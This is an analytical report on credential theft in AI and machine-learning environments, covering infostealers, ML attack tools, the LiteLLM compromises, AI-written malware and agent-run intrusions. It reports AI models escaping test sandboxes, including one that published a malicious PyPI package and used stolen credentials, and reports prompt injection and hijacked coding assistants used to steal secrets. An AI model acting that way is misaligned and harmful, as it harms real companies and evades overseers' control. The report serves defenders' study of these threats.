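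KELA, a threat intelligence firm, tracked nearly 2.9 billion compromised credentials in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Track 2.9 Billion Compromised Credentials* (2026). Nobody knows how many of them still worked. Infostealers were the original source of at least 347 million of the credentials, taken from about 3.9 million machines, an average of roughly 90 per machine. One infection can therefore expose a person's work accounts along with their other accounts. Infections of Macs, which many software teams use, rose from under 1,000 in 2024 to more than 70,000.

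IBM (2026) reports that infostealers exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. Hurley (2026) points out in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* that someone who logs in with one could read the owner's past conversations, which may reveal a company's plans and intellectual property. However, thieves may never have used most of these credentials. The count is also not good evidence that they wanted AI accounts, because an infostealer takes whatever passwords the browser has saved. The count would rise with ChatGPT's popularity even if no thief were targeting it.

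With a stolen API key, an attacker can use a service at the owner's expense and sometimes reach files stored there. An agent's configuration may be more valuable, because it lists the tools the agent can call and can contain the keys for each of them. Infostealers can take a configuration saved on an infected laptop, but how often they do is much less clear. Entro's 0.2% figure comes from the npm worm, not from rented infostealers, and it combines agent credentials with ordinary AI keys.

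### Research tools for machine learning platforms

Security researchers have published programs that are specific to machine learning, unlike Rclone or a typical infostealer. Three of them illustrate the range of these programs.

Hawkins's team maintains a testing program called MLOKit. The team's earlier work covered model theft from Azure ML, BigML and Google's Vertex AI, and Hawkins has since extended that work to Amazon SageMaker and MLflow. MLOKit can download models, and it can also replace a stored model with a tampered one so that a client can find out whether anyone would notice. The tester must already have valid credentials, because MLOKit doesn't break into systems. Read access is enough to copy a model, so a company can't prevent theft just by withholding administrator rights.

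Hawkins published the research along with ways to detect these attacks. One is a search that flags any account that lists a company's SageMaker models and downloads files within the same 24 hours. Owners of MLflow servers have to turn on detailed logging before they can run a similar check.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM researchers released in 2018, is a software library for testing and defending models, not the platforms that store them. Developers use it to find out whether small changes to an input can fool a model, whether tampered training data can corrupt it, and whether an outsider could use its answers to copy it or learn whose data it was trained on. Only the tests for copying a model and identifying people in its training data concern data theft, and neither involves searching a company's files.

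Microsoft and MITRE built Arsenal together for security staff without a deep background in machine learning. MITRE (2023) describes it as a plug-in for CALDERA, a platform that imitates a chosen type of attacker on a network. Arsenal lets CALDERA run attacks from Counterfit, Microsoft's library of attacks on AI models, following the techniques in ATLAS. Its makers wanted to test models as parts of a company's network, because existing automated tools were better suited to studying particular flaws in a model. At launch, Arsenal included a limited number of attacker profiles.

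### Should researchers publish such tools?

Critics of publishing attack tools can cite Mimikatz. Its author wrote it in 2011 to show that Windows kept encrypted passwords in memory along with the key to decrypt them. Microsoft added protections many years ago, but the program gained new functions, and Broadcom calls it by far the most frequently used tool for stealing credentials. The code is public, so anyone can adapt it.

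Selling a tool instead of giving it away doesn't necessarily keep it from criminals. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for security tests, yet its main component, BEACON, was the malware family Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, before falling to fourth place in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Its share in Mandiant's ransomware cases dropped from 11% in 2024 to about 2% in 2025. Attackers had alternatives, such as Impacket, a free set of programs for working with network protocols. Sophos found that use of Impacket rose by 83% in a year. Impacket needs Python, which Sophos advises companies to block on machines that have no use for it. Withdrawing one published tool may therefore achieve little while similar ones are available.

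Supporters answer that defenders need the same programs. Leon notes that the threat intelligence groups that reported TruffleHog in attacks also advised companies to run it on their own systems. Arsenal makes testing possible at companies that cannot hire a machine learning security specialist. Published tools are also easier to recognise. TruffleHog identifies itself to the services it contacts, and Hawkins shows MLflow owners how to search their logs for MLOKit's name.

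Sophos's data offer some support for the idea that publication gives defenders time. The median gap between the public demonstration of a software flaw and an attacker's use of it was 296.5 days. But Sophos could confirm which flaw attackers had used in only 52 cases, and more than two-thirds of those involved a single flaw in SonicWall firewalls. Flaws also differ from tools like MLOKit because a manufacturer can repair them. MLOKit uses valid credentials and the platforms' normal functions, so publishing it doesn't prompt a repair that would make it useless.

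MLOKit adds limited harm because a thief with a working key can already download a model with the cloud provider's own client. It mainly saves the trouble of learning each platform. Arsenal and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could help a criminal more, because they package expertise that is hard to acquire.

Investigators have seen criminals use TruffleHog, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike. The evidence that criminals use the machine learning tools is much weaker. Hawkins's thefts with MLOKit were authorised tests, which show that the method works on real companies' systems but not that criminals use it. Several of the 16 programs Cisco Talos lists could copy a model, but none was made for machine learning platforms, though the list isn't meant to be complete. ATLAS labels published code for attacking models as Realized, but that label would apply whether an attacker used the code to fool a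 classifier or to steal data.

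## When do attackers write their own tools, and what has AI changed?

Writing a new program takes time and skill, and it may not work, as happened with Shai-Hulud's code for emptying password vaults. Distinctive code also helps investigators connect one break-in to another. An attacker who can copy a company's files with Rclone therefore has little reason to write their own tool.

A custom tool can be worth writing when the target is unusual. General programs copy files and search for passwords, but they aren't built for the database layout of a particular AI product. Attackers may also write their own tools to avoid security software that recognises the well-known programs, as the Trigona affiliates perhaps did, or to take only certain records. For example, the insurer's AI gateway might hold years of logged prompts alongside a few kilobytes of provider keys. A program that takes only the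 keys finishes sooner and creates less traffic that could be noticed.

### An attack aimed at one product's database

In April 2026 someone sent requests of this kind to LiteLLM, the AI gateway. Every program that uses the gateway sends a key, which LiteLLM looks up in its database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted whatever the sender supplied directly into the database query, so a sender could supply part of a query instead of a key and try to make the database return something else. This type of flaw, called SQL injection, is old and well understood. LiteLLM ran the lookup before deciding whether to let the sender in, so anyone who could reach the gateway could try it. The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was in the genuine software and is separate from the malicious LiteLLM releases that attackers have also published.

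Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that his team at the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the LiteLLM vulnerability on 26 April, 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which feeds many companies' automatic alerts. LiteLLM's maintainers had published the advisory on their own project page on 20 April. That gave an attacker who watched the page more than five days to prepare, compared with the day and a half that defenders relying on the alerts had to respond.

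The requests targeted the three tables that hold the virtual keys, the credentials for AI providers, and the gateway's settings. The sender ignored the tables of users and teams. When one form of a table's name returned nothing, the sender tried the exact form LiteLLM uses. Clark infers that the operator had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply much effort, because the notes on the fix named all three tables. The later requests look automated. A second address on the same network sent a similar set in 25 seconds, ending with a crude attempt to get any record.

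Sysdig did not confirm a theft and saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards. The case is good evidence that attackers now prepare requests specifically for AI gateways, but weak evidence that they succeed. It also shows how little work customisation can take, since the tool may have been little more than a short list of requests. Clark advises companies to update LiteLLM, keep gateways off the open internet, and replace every key held by a gateway that was exposed while vulnerable.

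### Programs that AI writes beforehand

AI models make custom tools even less work to make. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 574 (69%) had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop capabilities, nearly always malware, and about 56% had used them to collect data from a computer. These aren't shares of all attackers, because Anthropic sees only its own users and the analysis covers only accounts with enough detail to classify.

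Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one such developer, a Russian speaker who had Claude write malware that could take screenshots and send data out, and who disguised it as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading software. Copies reached VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. They came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which may mean that the malware was already in use, but Anthropic identifies no victims or stolen data. The developer knew the internals of Windows well and directed the work throughout, using Claude mainly for implementation.

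By 2026 some attackers had also automated the maintenance of their tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. Its tools included a program that took passwords from browsers. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Previously, a human programmer had to do this work after each new detection. In this operation, people still chose the targets but otherwise mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

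The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and Europe. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority and the complete development kit for a drone's vision system from another victim. Anthropic is not the only source for the group's use of hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, because Microsoft published its own account of that method.

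### Commands that AI generates during an intrusion

In other cases the malware contacts a model after reaching the victim's computer. On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to executive government authorities. The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials (The Hacker News, 2025). The attachment contained malware called LAMEHUG (CERT-UA, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*, 2025). CERT-UA attributed it with medium confidence to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored group.

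LAMEHUG sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model available through Hugging Face. The model returned short Windows commands, which the malware ran on the victim's computer to gather details of the system and documents from particular folders. LAMEHUG sent the results to the attackers' server. Google, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) also lists it as the first known case.

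The attackers had written the requests in advance, including the targets and the kinds of data, so the model supplied only the wording of the commands. An ordinary script with the commands built in could have done the same job. Because the commands are generated on the spot, a scanner won't find them in the file, though it could still find the requests. The method fails if the computer can't reach the model. An unexpected connection to Hugging Face would be a useful warning sign in most government offices, but it would look like normal work in a machine learning environment.

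Few attackers seem to have copied the idea at first. In November 2025, Google classed the ransomware PROMPTLOCK as an experimental proof of concept. PROMPTLOCK uses a model to write scripts that find, steal and encrypt files.

The attackers who compromised Nx, a software-building tool, used AI assistants that the victims had installed themselves. On 26 August 2025 they published tampered versions of Nx on npm, where it had 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). These versions stayed available for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*).

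The malware checked whether the developer had a command-line assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it instructed the assistant to search the computer for items such as private keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*. It then used the victim's own GitHub token to post the results in a public repository under the victim's name. Investigators found 2,349 secrets, most of them GitHub credentials, in 1,346 of these repositories. On 28 August the attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public too, according to GitGuardian (2025).

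The attackers wrote the instruction beforehand, and the assistant on each machine worked out how to carry it out without supervision. Using the victim's assistant saved them the cost of running a model, and the assistant might already have permission to read sensitive files. The totals don't show how many of the secrets an assistant found. AI wasn't essential to this kind of theft, since Shai-Hulud carried out a similar search with TruffleHog less than a month later.

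### Agents that choose their own steps

An attacker can give an AI agent a goal and let it decide how to pursue it, which may include writing a new program. The table compares four documented operations. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups that misuse AI.

| Operation | Date | Targets | Data taken | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign (GTG-2002) | Reported August 2025 | At least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies | Medical, financial and identity records; controlled defence documents | Goals, preferred methods and general direction |
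| Chinese state espionage (GTG-1002) | Detected mid-September 2025 | About 30 organisations, a handful of them breached | Credentials, system settings, proprietary information | Targets, and approval of the main steps |
| Theft from AI companies (GTG-50020) | Reported September 2026 | One AI vendor, then about 30 AI companies | The vendor's keys for several AI providers | Targets and goals |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face's production systems | Some internal datasets and service credentials | The test that the models were meant to take |

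In the extortion campaign, a criminal gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent searched networks, gathered credentials and chose which data to take. It also examined victims' finances to set ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. To relay traffic, it adapted an existing program and wrote a new one. In August, Anthropic said Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, but three months later it described humans as "very much in the loop" in the same campaign. The later wording suggests that the operator supervised Claude more closely than the first account implied.

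Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more independent system. Its operators posed as employees of security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In its example of a database theft, Claude logs in with stolen credentials, works out how the database is organised, extracts the account details and sorts them by intelligence value. This takes two to six hours. A person then spends 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

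These spies wrote very little malware and relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. The software they did write was mainly MCP servers and other programs that connected Claude to those tools. An agent can reduce the need for a custom collection tool because it can use ordinary programs to make sense of an unfamiliar database. But Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

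The 2026 cases involve larger thefts and more AI companies. According to Anthropic, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

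GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking sites, used prompt injection to get the credentials held by an AI vendor's automated testing system, including working keys for several AI providers. The attacker then ran further attacks at the vendor's expense and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. They wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

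Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, not agents working for a thief. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated security removed it. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one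 at a security company that scans packages for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get into a database.

Nobody had told Claude Mythos 5 to attack a real company. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but Anthropic later concluded that it had disregarded considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic believes the safeguards it applies to released models would have blocked the attack, but the test ran without them. The incident still shows that a current model can write a collection tool, deliver it and use what it collects without human help.

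### Does AI lower the skill that attackers need?

Some attackers seem to depend on AI for skills they lack. Anthropic found a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom who apparently could not implement encryption without Claude, but sold working packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic also reports that in spring 2026 a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to attack 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. The activist built a scanner for exposed API keys, used stolen keys to run the campaign, and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases. Anthropic's evidence for what these people could have done without Claude is indirect, because it comes from how they used it.

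Guru and colleagues tried to measure the change by scoring each account on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The score measures how concerning an account is, not whether its attacks succeeded.

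Sceptics can reply that most of the malware investigators find is still conventional, and Anthropic's own cases partly support them. None of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers got in through familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. Even the ShinyHunters affiliates used TruffleHog to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets. Guru and colleagues found that only 6.5% of the accounts they studied used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network, although AI help with automated exfiltration became somewhat more common during the year.

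Both positions can be right, because the type of malware is poor evidence of how much AI contributed. A program like LAMEHUG is easy to identify because it contacts a model. But an infostealer that Claude wrote may look like any other infostealer, and an agent running Rclone leaves the same traces as a person running it. So incident investigators are likely to undercount the use of AI. AI companies can see it directly, but they publish their most notable cases, which are little help in estimating how common it is.

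The developer who knew Windows well and the Russian spies could already do much of what they asked of Claude, and AI let them do more of it, faster. For the ransomware seller, AI seems to have made up for missing knowledge as well. The evidence that AI saves labour is stronger than the evidence that it replaces skill, and saving labour alone can make smaller targets, such as a mid-sized insurer, worth attacking.

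The sceptics' case has weakened during 2026. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, Google was describing attackers' use of AI as industrial in scale. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google had found the first case of criminals attacking a previously unknown software flaw with an exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose automated research found more than a dozen possible flaws of this kind in a month.

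Conventional methods remain common partly because they still work, so their popularity is weak evidence of what current models can do. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have extra safeguards or restricted access. The attacks it documented in 2026 used less capable models.

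## How are collection tools delivered through packages and model files?

An attacker who has rented, written or generated a collection tool still has to get it onto a machine that holds something worth taking. The attacker can hide it in a software package that the machine's owner will install. The tool then runs with the owner's permissions, and the attacker doesn't need to break in.

AI packages are efficient carriers for collection tools because the machines they are installed on often hold credentials. A developer who works with AI models often has cloud credentials, keys for model providers and a GitHub token on one computer. Companies also install packages in build pipelines, the automated build and test servers that the second Shai-Hulud wave infected. A pipeline may reinstall every package many times a day, and it needs keys to fetch code and publish the result.

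LiteLLM, the gateway that holds a company's AI provider keys, is a good example. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites 95 million downloads in a month, and Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives a similar rate of three million a day. Some users get LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as one of their own components. The insurer's data scientists might receive it this way.

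### An early case: PyTorch in 2022

The December 2022 attack on PyTorch used a simpler method than the later attacks. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" versions at the time needed a component called torchtriton from PyTorch's own package index. The attacker put a package with the same name on PyPI, and the standard Python installer downloaded it instead of the genuine one.

Linux users who installed a nightly version of PyTorch with that installer between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. The stable version was unaffected. The malware ran only if a program loaded the component, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably had no data taken.

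The attacker did not need access to any PyTorch account. The two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 were more serious because the attackers published under the project's real name.

### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws. Companies run it in their build pipelines, where it can have access to their keys. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a poisoned release. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A pipeline that requested an older, trusted version by its label could therefore receive the malicious one.

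TeamPCP used the same infrastructure to attack another security scanner, Checkmarx's KICS, on 23 March, and reached LiteLLM a day later. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version, and that the poisoned scanner took the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

Accounts differ on where this happened. Snyk describes a theft from a GitHub build machine, while BoostSecurity connects Trivy to LiteLLM's pipeline at CircleCI, a different build service. LiteLLM is more cautious in its *Security Update* (2026), saying that it believes the compromise came from Trivy and that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised.

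The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so inspecting that code would not have revealed the malware. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malware in the code that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM.

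The malware searched environment variables (settings that programs read when they run) for passwords and keys. It also looked for SSH keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It could also spread to Kubernetes clusters, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), and Sonatype found that it could install more malware.

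A mistake by the attackers led to the discovery. The startup file in version 1.82.8 launched new processes, each of which read the same file and launched more, until a computer at FutureSearch crashed. Integrity360 (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. When someone reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers flooded the discussion with automated comments and closed it from a maintainer's account.

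### Forty minutes or three hours?

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) repeats the figure. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost exactly three hours after the first upload. Sonatype estimates that the versions were available for at least two hours.

The longer figure fits the other evidence better. Forty minutes from the first upload at 10:39 would end at 11:19, but FutureSearch, which first reported the compromise to PyPI, discovered it about half an hour later. The 40 minutes may describe only part of the incident, but LiteLLM counts them from 10:39.

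Companies that need to know whether they were exposed should use neither figure as a cut-off. LiteLLM treats any unpinned installation (one that didn't specify an exact version) between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as a possible exposure. It also published user-contributed scripts that search a company's build records for the malicious versions, but by default these cover only the period up to 12:44 UTC. A company that changed the date but kept the default hours could miss an installation in the last 54 minutes before the quarantine.

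OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws that security products consult, published the official warning at 16:15 UTC, after PyPI had deleted both versions. The warning came too late to stop anyone from installing the malware, but its advice to revoke exposed credentials was still useful.

### What surfaced in August

For almost five months, outsiders had little idea who had lost data. On 11 August the security company CloudSEK published an analysis of stolen data that the attackers had left in public. The analysis identified more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, according to *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026). The organisations named in reports include NVIDIA, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group.

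An organisation's presence in this data doesn't prove that anyone broke into its systems. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. Some keys had probably expired, and others may not have given access to anything important. But G DATA (2026) warns that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials, so a company that found no intruder in March could still have one later.

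The figure of 434,000 pipelines is surprisingly high. At three million downloads a day, all versions of LiteLLM together would have about 375,000 downloads in three hours, which is too few even if every download were malicious and went to a different pipeline. Downloads may have been unusually frequent that morning, and one download can serve several pipelines. The data may also include victims of the wider campaign. According to Snyk, the poisoned Trivy release carried the same credential-stealing code and sent data to the same infrastructure as the later operations, which would make the victims hard to separate.

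Reports of the data's size also conflict. One figure for the stolen credentials is 153 gigabytes, but it is unconfirmed. It could be right, since it comes to about 350 kilobytes for each of the 434,000 pipelines, enough for many keys and the settings files around them. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* gives a much larger amount in its headline. Both could be right if the terabytes include other files, such as logs or source code. Neither figure is a good measure of harm, because keys take up so little space.

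Trend Micro describes a TeamPCP campaign that ran across PyPI, npm, Docker Hub, GitHub's build service and a registry of code editor extensions, and reached LiteLLM through the tools its developers used. TeamPCP did not target AI companies in particular. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to the group.

### October 2026: the key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. In October an unidentified attacker got that pipeline to publish malware.

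*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the keys they needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key.

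The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and took a GitHub token held by the agents' system. The agents needed only enough access to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's permissions. GitHub also treated anyone using the token as having already passed the second login step, so it didn't require further proof before sensitive changes.

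The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's build pipeline that sent out the secrets stored there, including two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of the two runs minutes later. The attacker also got into other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to AI providers.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release system take its code from a lookalike repository. The system's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. Normally a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another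 to approve it.

The relaxed rule was probably not decisive, since Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove it anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to make the activity look normal. The unrevoked key and the excessive permissions of the token behind it were more important failures.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and the malicious container images appeared six minutes later. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and many companies install LiteLLM this way. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. It was early morning for most of LiteLLM's staff, who learned of the attack shortly before 13:00.

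PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, about an hour and three-quarters after it appeared there. The often-quoted "two hours" is roughly right for PyPI but too short for the container images. LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the container registry, and the images stayed up until 14:20, more than two and a half hours after they appeared.

### What the October malware took

The compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 release on PyPI contained a credential stealer and a backdoor that let the attacker run more code later. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that both ran every time Python started. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's analysis, describes the same startup mechanism. On a data scientist's laptop with this release installed, opening an unrelated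 notebook could have been enough to run the malware.

The stealer took a wider range of credentials than LiteLLM had listed for the March versions. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), a German report based partly on Singh's analysis, adds passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI developer tools to the list. On rented cloud machines, the malware also requested the machine's own credentials from the provider's internal service, so a company that had kept keys out of its files could still have lost these credentials.

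The malware also took the provider keys in LiteLLM's database, according to Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*. The SQL injection attempts in April had targeted the same database from outside. Malware inside a package can reach the database more easily because it already runs on the machine that has access to it.

Wiz estimated that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz researchers also saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. PyPI had blocked the package nearly three hours before that. A victim who waited until the next working day to replace stolen keys could have been too late to stop the attacker from using them.

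The attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. Wiz connected this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals use someone else's account to run AI services at the owner's expense. The search for AI provider keys inside LiteLLM's own systems fits the same motive. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

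| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attackers could publish | A PyPI token stolen through Trivy | GitHub tokens stolen with the help of a leaked master key |
| Time on PyPI | Probably about three hours | About an hour and three-quarters |
| Official container images | Clean | Malicious for more than two and a half hours |
| When the malware ran | With the gateway; in 1.82.8, also whenever Python started | Whenever Python started |
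| Main targets | Cloud, database and login credentials | The same, plus browser passwords, AI tool tokens and stored provider keys |
| What happened to the credentials | Data linked to more than 2,500 organisations surfaced in August | Someone tested Amazon logins within about four and a half hours |

The container images were clean in March because LiteLLM had pinned their components, which kept out the bad PyPI versions. In October, the release system built the images from the attacker's code. LiteLLM's pipeline also signed the release, so checking the signature would not have protected customers. Customers on the company's private enterprise version were not affected, according to LiteLLM (2026).

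None of these accounts lists model weights or training data among what the malware collected, but an attacker could use a stolen cloud credential to copy them from storage later.

### Other AI packages

On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, in an attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, which Python programs use to access models from the French company Mistral. The malware in it ran only when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM reported that its users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads mistralai. If the malware had used a startup hook like LiteLLM's, avoiding loading the package would not have protected anyone who had it installed.

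Two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, also appeared in November 2026. Unlike a gateway, an agent toolkit runs inside individual applications, next to the credentials for the tools each agent calls. If the insurer had an agent that read claims and sent emails, malware in its toolkit could search for the database password and the mail account's token. It might find fewer provider keys than in a gateway, but it would be closer to the customer records.

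### Why downloads are not a count of victims

The 49,000 downloads in October are not a count of the companies or computers that lost credentials. A build pipeline that starts with an empty machine each time may download the same package dozens of times in an hour. Security companies also download new releases automatically to inspect them, as one did with the package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

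A download also doesn't show that the malware ran, found anything or sent data out. The machine may have held no secrets, or a firewall may have blocked the connection. Sonatype says its tools blocked the March versions for its customers within seconds of publication.

The figure can also be too low. Many large companies keep an internal copy of PyPI, so one download can supply hundreds of employees. PyPI doesn't count container images either. That may be a serious omission for October, because several of the affected labels were ones that users follow to get the newest version. A company might also have built the bad package into its own software during those two hours and kept using it for days.

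Ten days after the October attack, Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody knew how many systems had installed the bad release. Download statistics give some idea of how far it spread. If LiteLLM still had about three million downloads a day in October, the bad release made up roughly a quarter of LiteLLM downloads while it was on PyPI. The rest presumably went to users who had pinned an older version or had not yet updated.

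Stolen data is better evidence, when investigators can get it. CloudSEK could identify organisations from the data the attackers had collected, as Wiz did after the second Shai-Hulud wave. But investigators still miss victims whose data the attackers kept private.

### How a model file can run code

Attackers can also deliver a tool in a model file. A file that contains only weights can't run a program, because weights are just numbers, but several popular formats can hold code as well.

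The best-known model file format that can carry a collection tool is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make Python call functions. An attacker can add instructions that start a collection tool and leave the model's weights unchanged. The tool runs when someone loads the file. The model may still work perfectly afterwards, in which case testing its accuracy would not reveal the tool. Python's documentation warns people to unpickle only data they trust, but PyTorch used pickle for saved models for years, and the habit of sharing pickle files spread with PyTorch.

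Other formats have related weaknesses. Keras, another machine learning framework, allows a model to include a layer of custom Python code. Some Hugging Face repositories include their own code for loading an unusual model, and the user must agree before Hugging Face's software runs it. As with the Colab notebook described earlier, a user in the habit of agreeing may not read the code first.

A model file reaches much the same machines as a package does. The insurer's data scientists might load a downloaded model on a laptop that holds cloud keys, or on a training machine that can read the claims data. But the attacker has to persuade someone to choose the model, whereas a compromised package like LiteLLM already has users who will update it without thinking.

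### What surveys of Hugging Face found

Researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face, but the number depends heavily on how "malicious" is defined. JFrog, a software security company, reported in February 2024 that it had found about 100 models with genuinely harmful code. Code in one of them opened a connection that would have given someone remote control of the computer. The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, so JFrog thought a researcher might be responsible. It still objected to the model, because anyone who loaded it would have their computer connect to a real server.

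*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. It found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,700, and nine datasets with malicious loading scripts.

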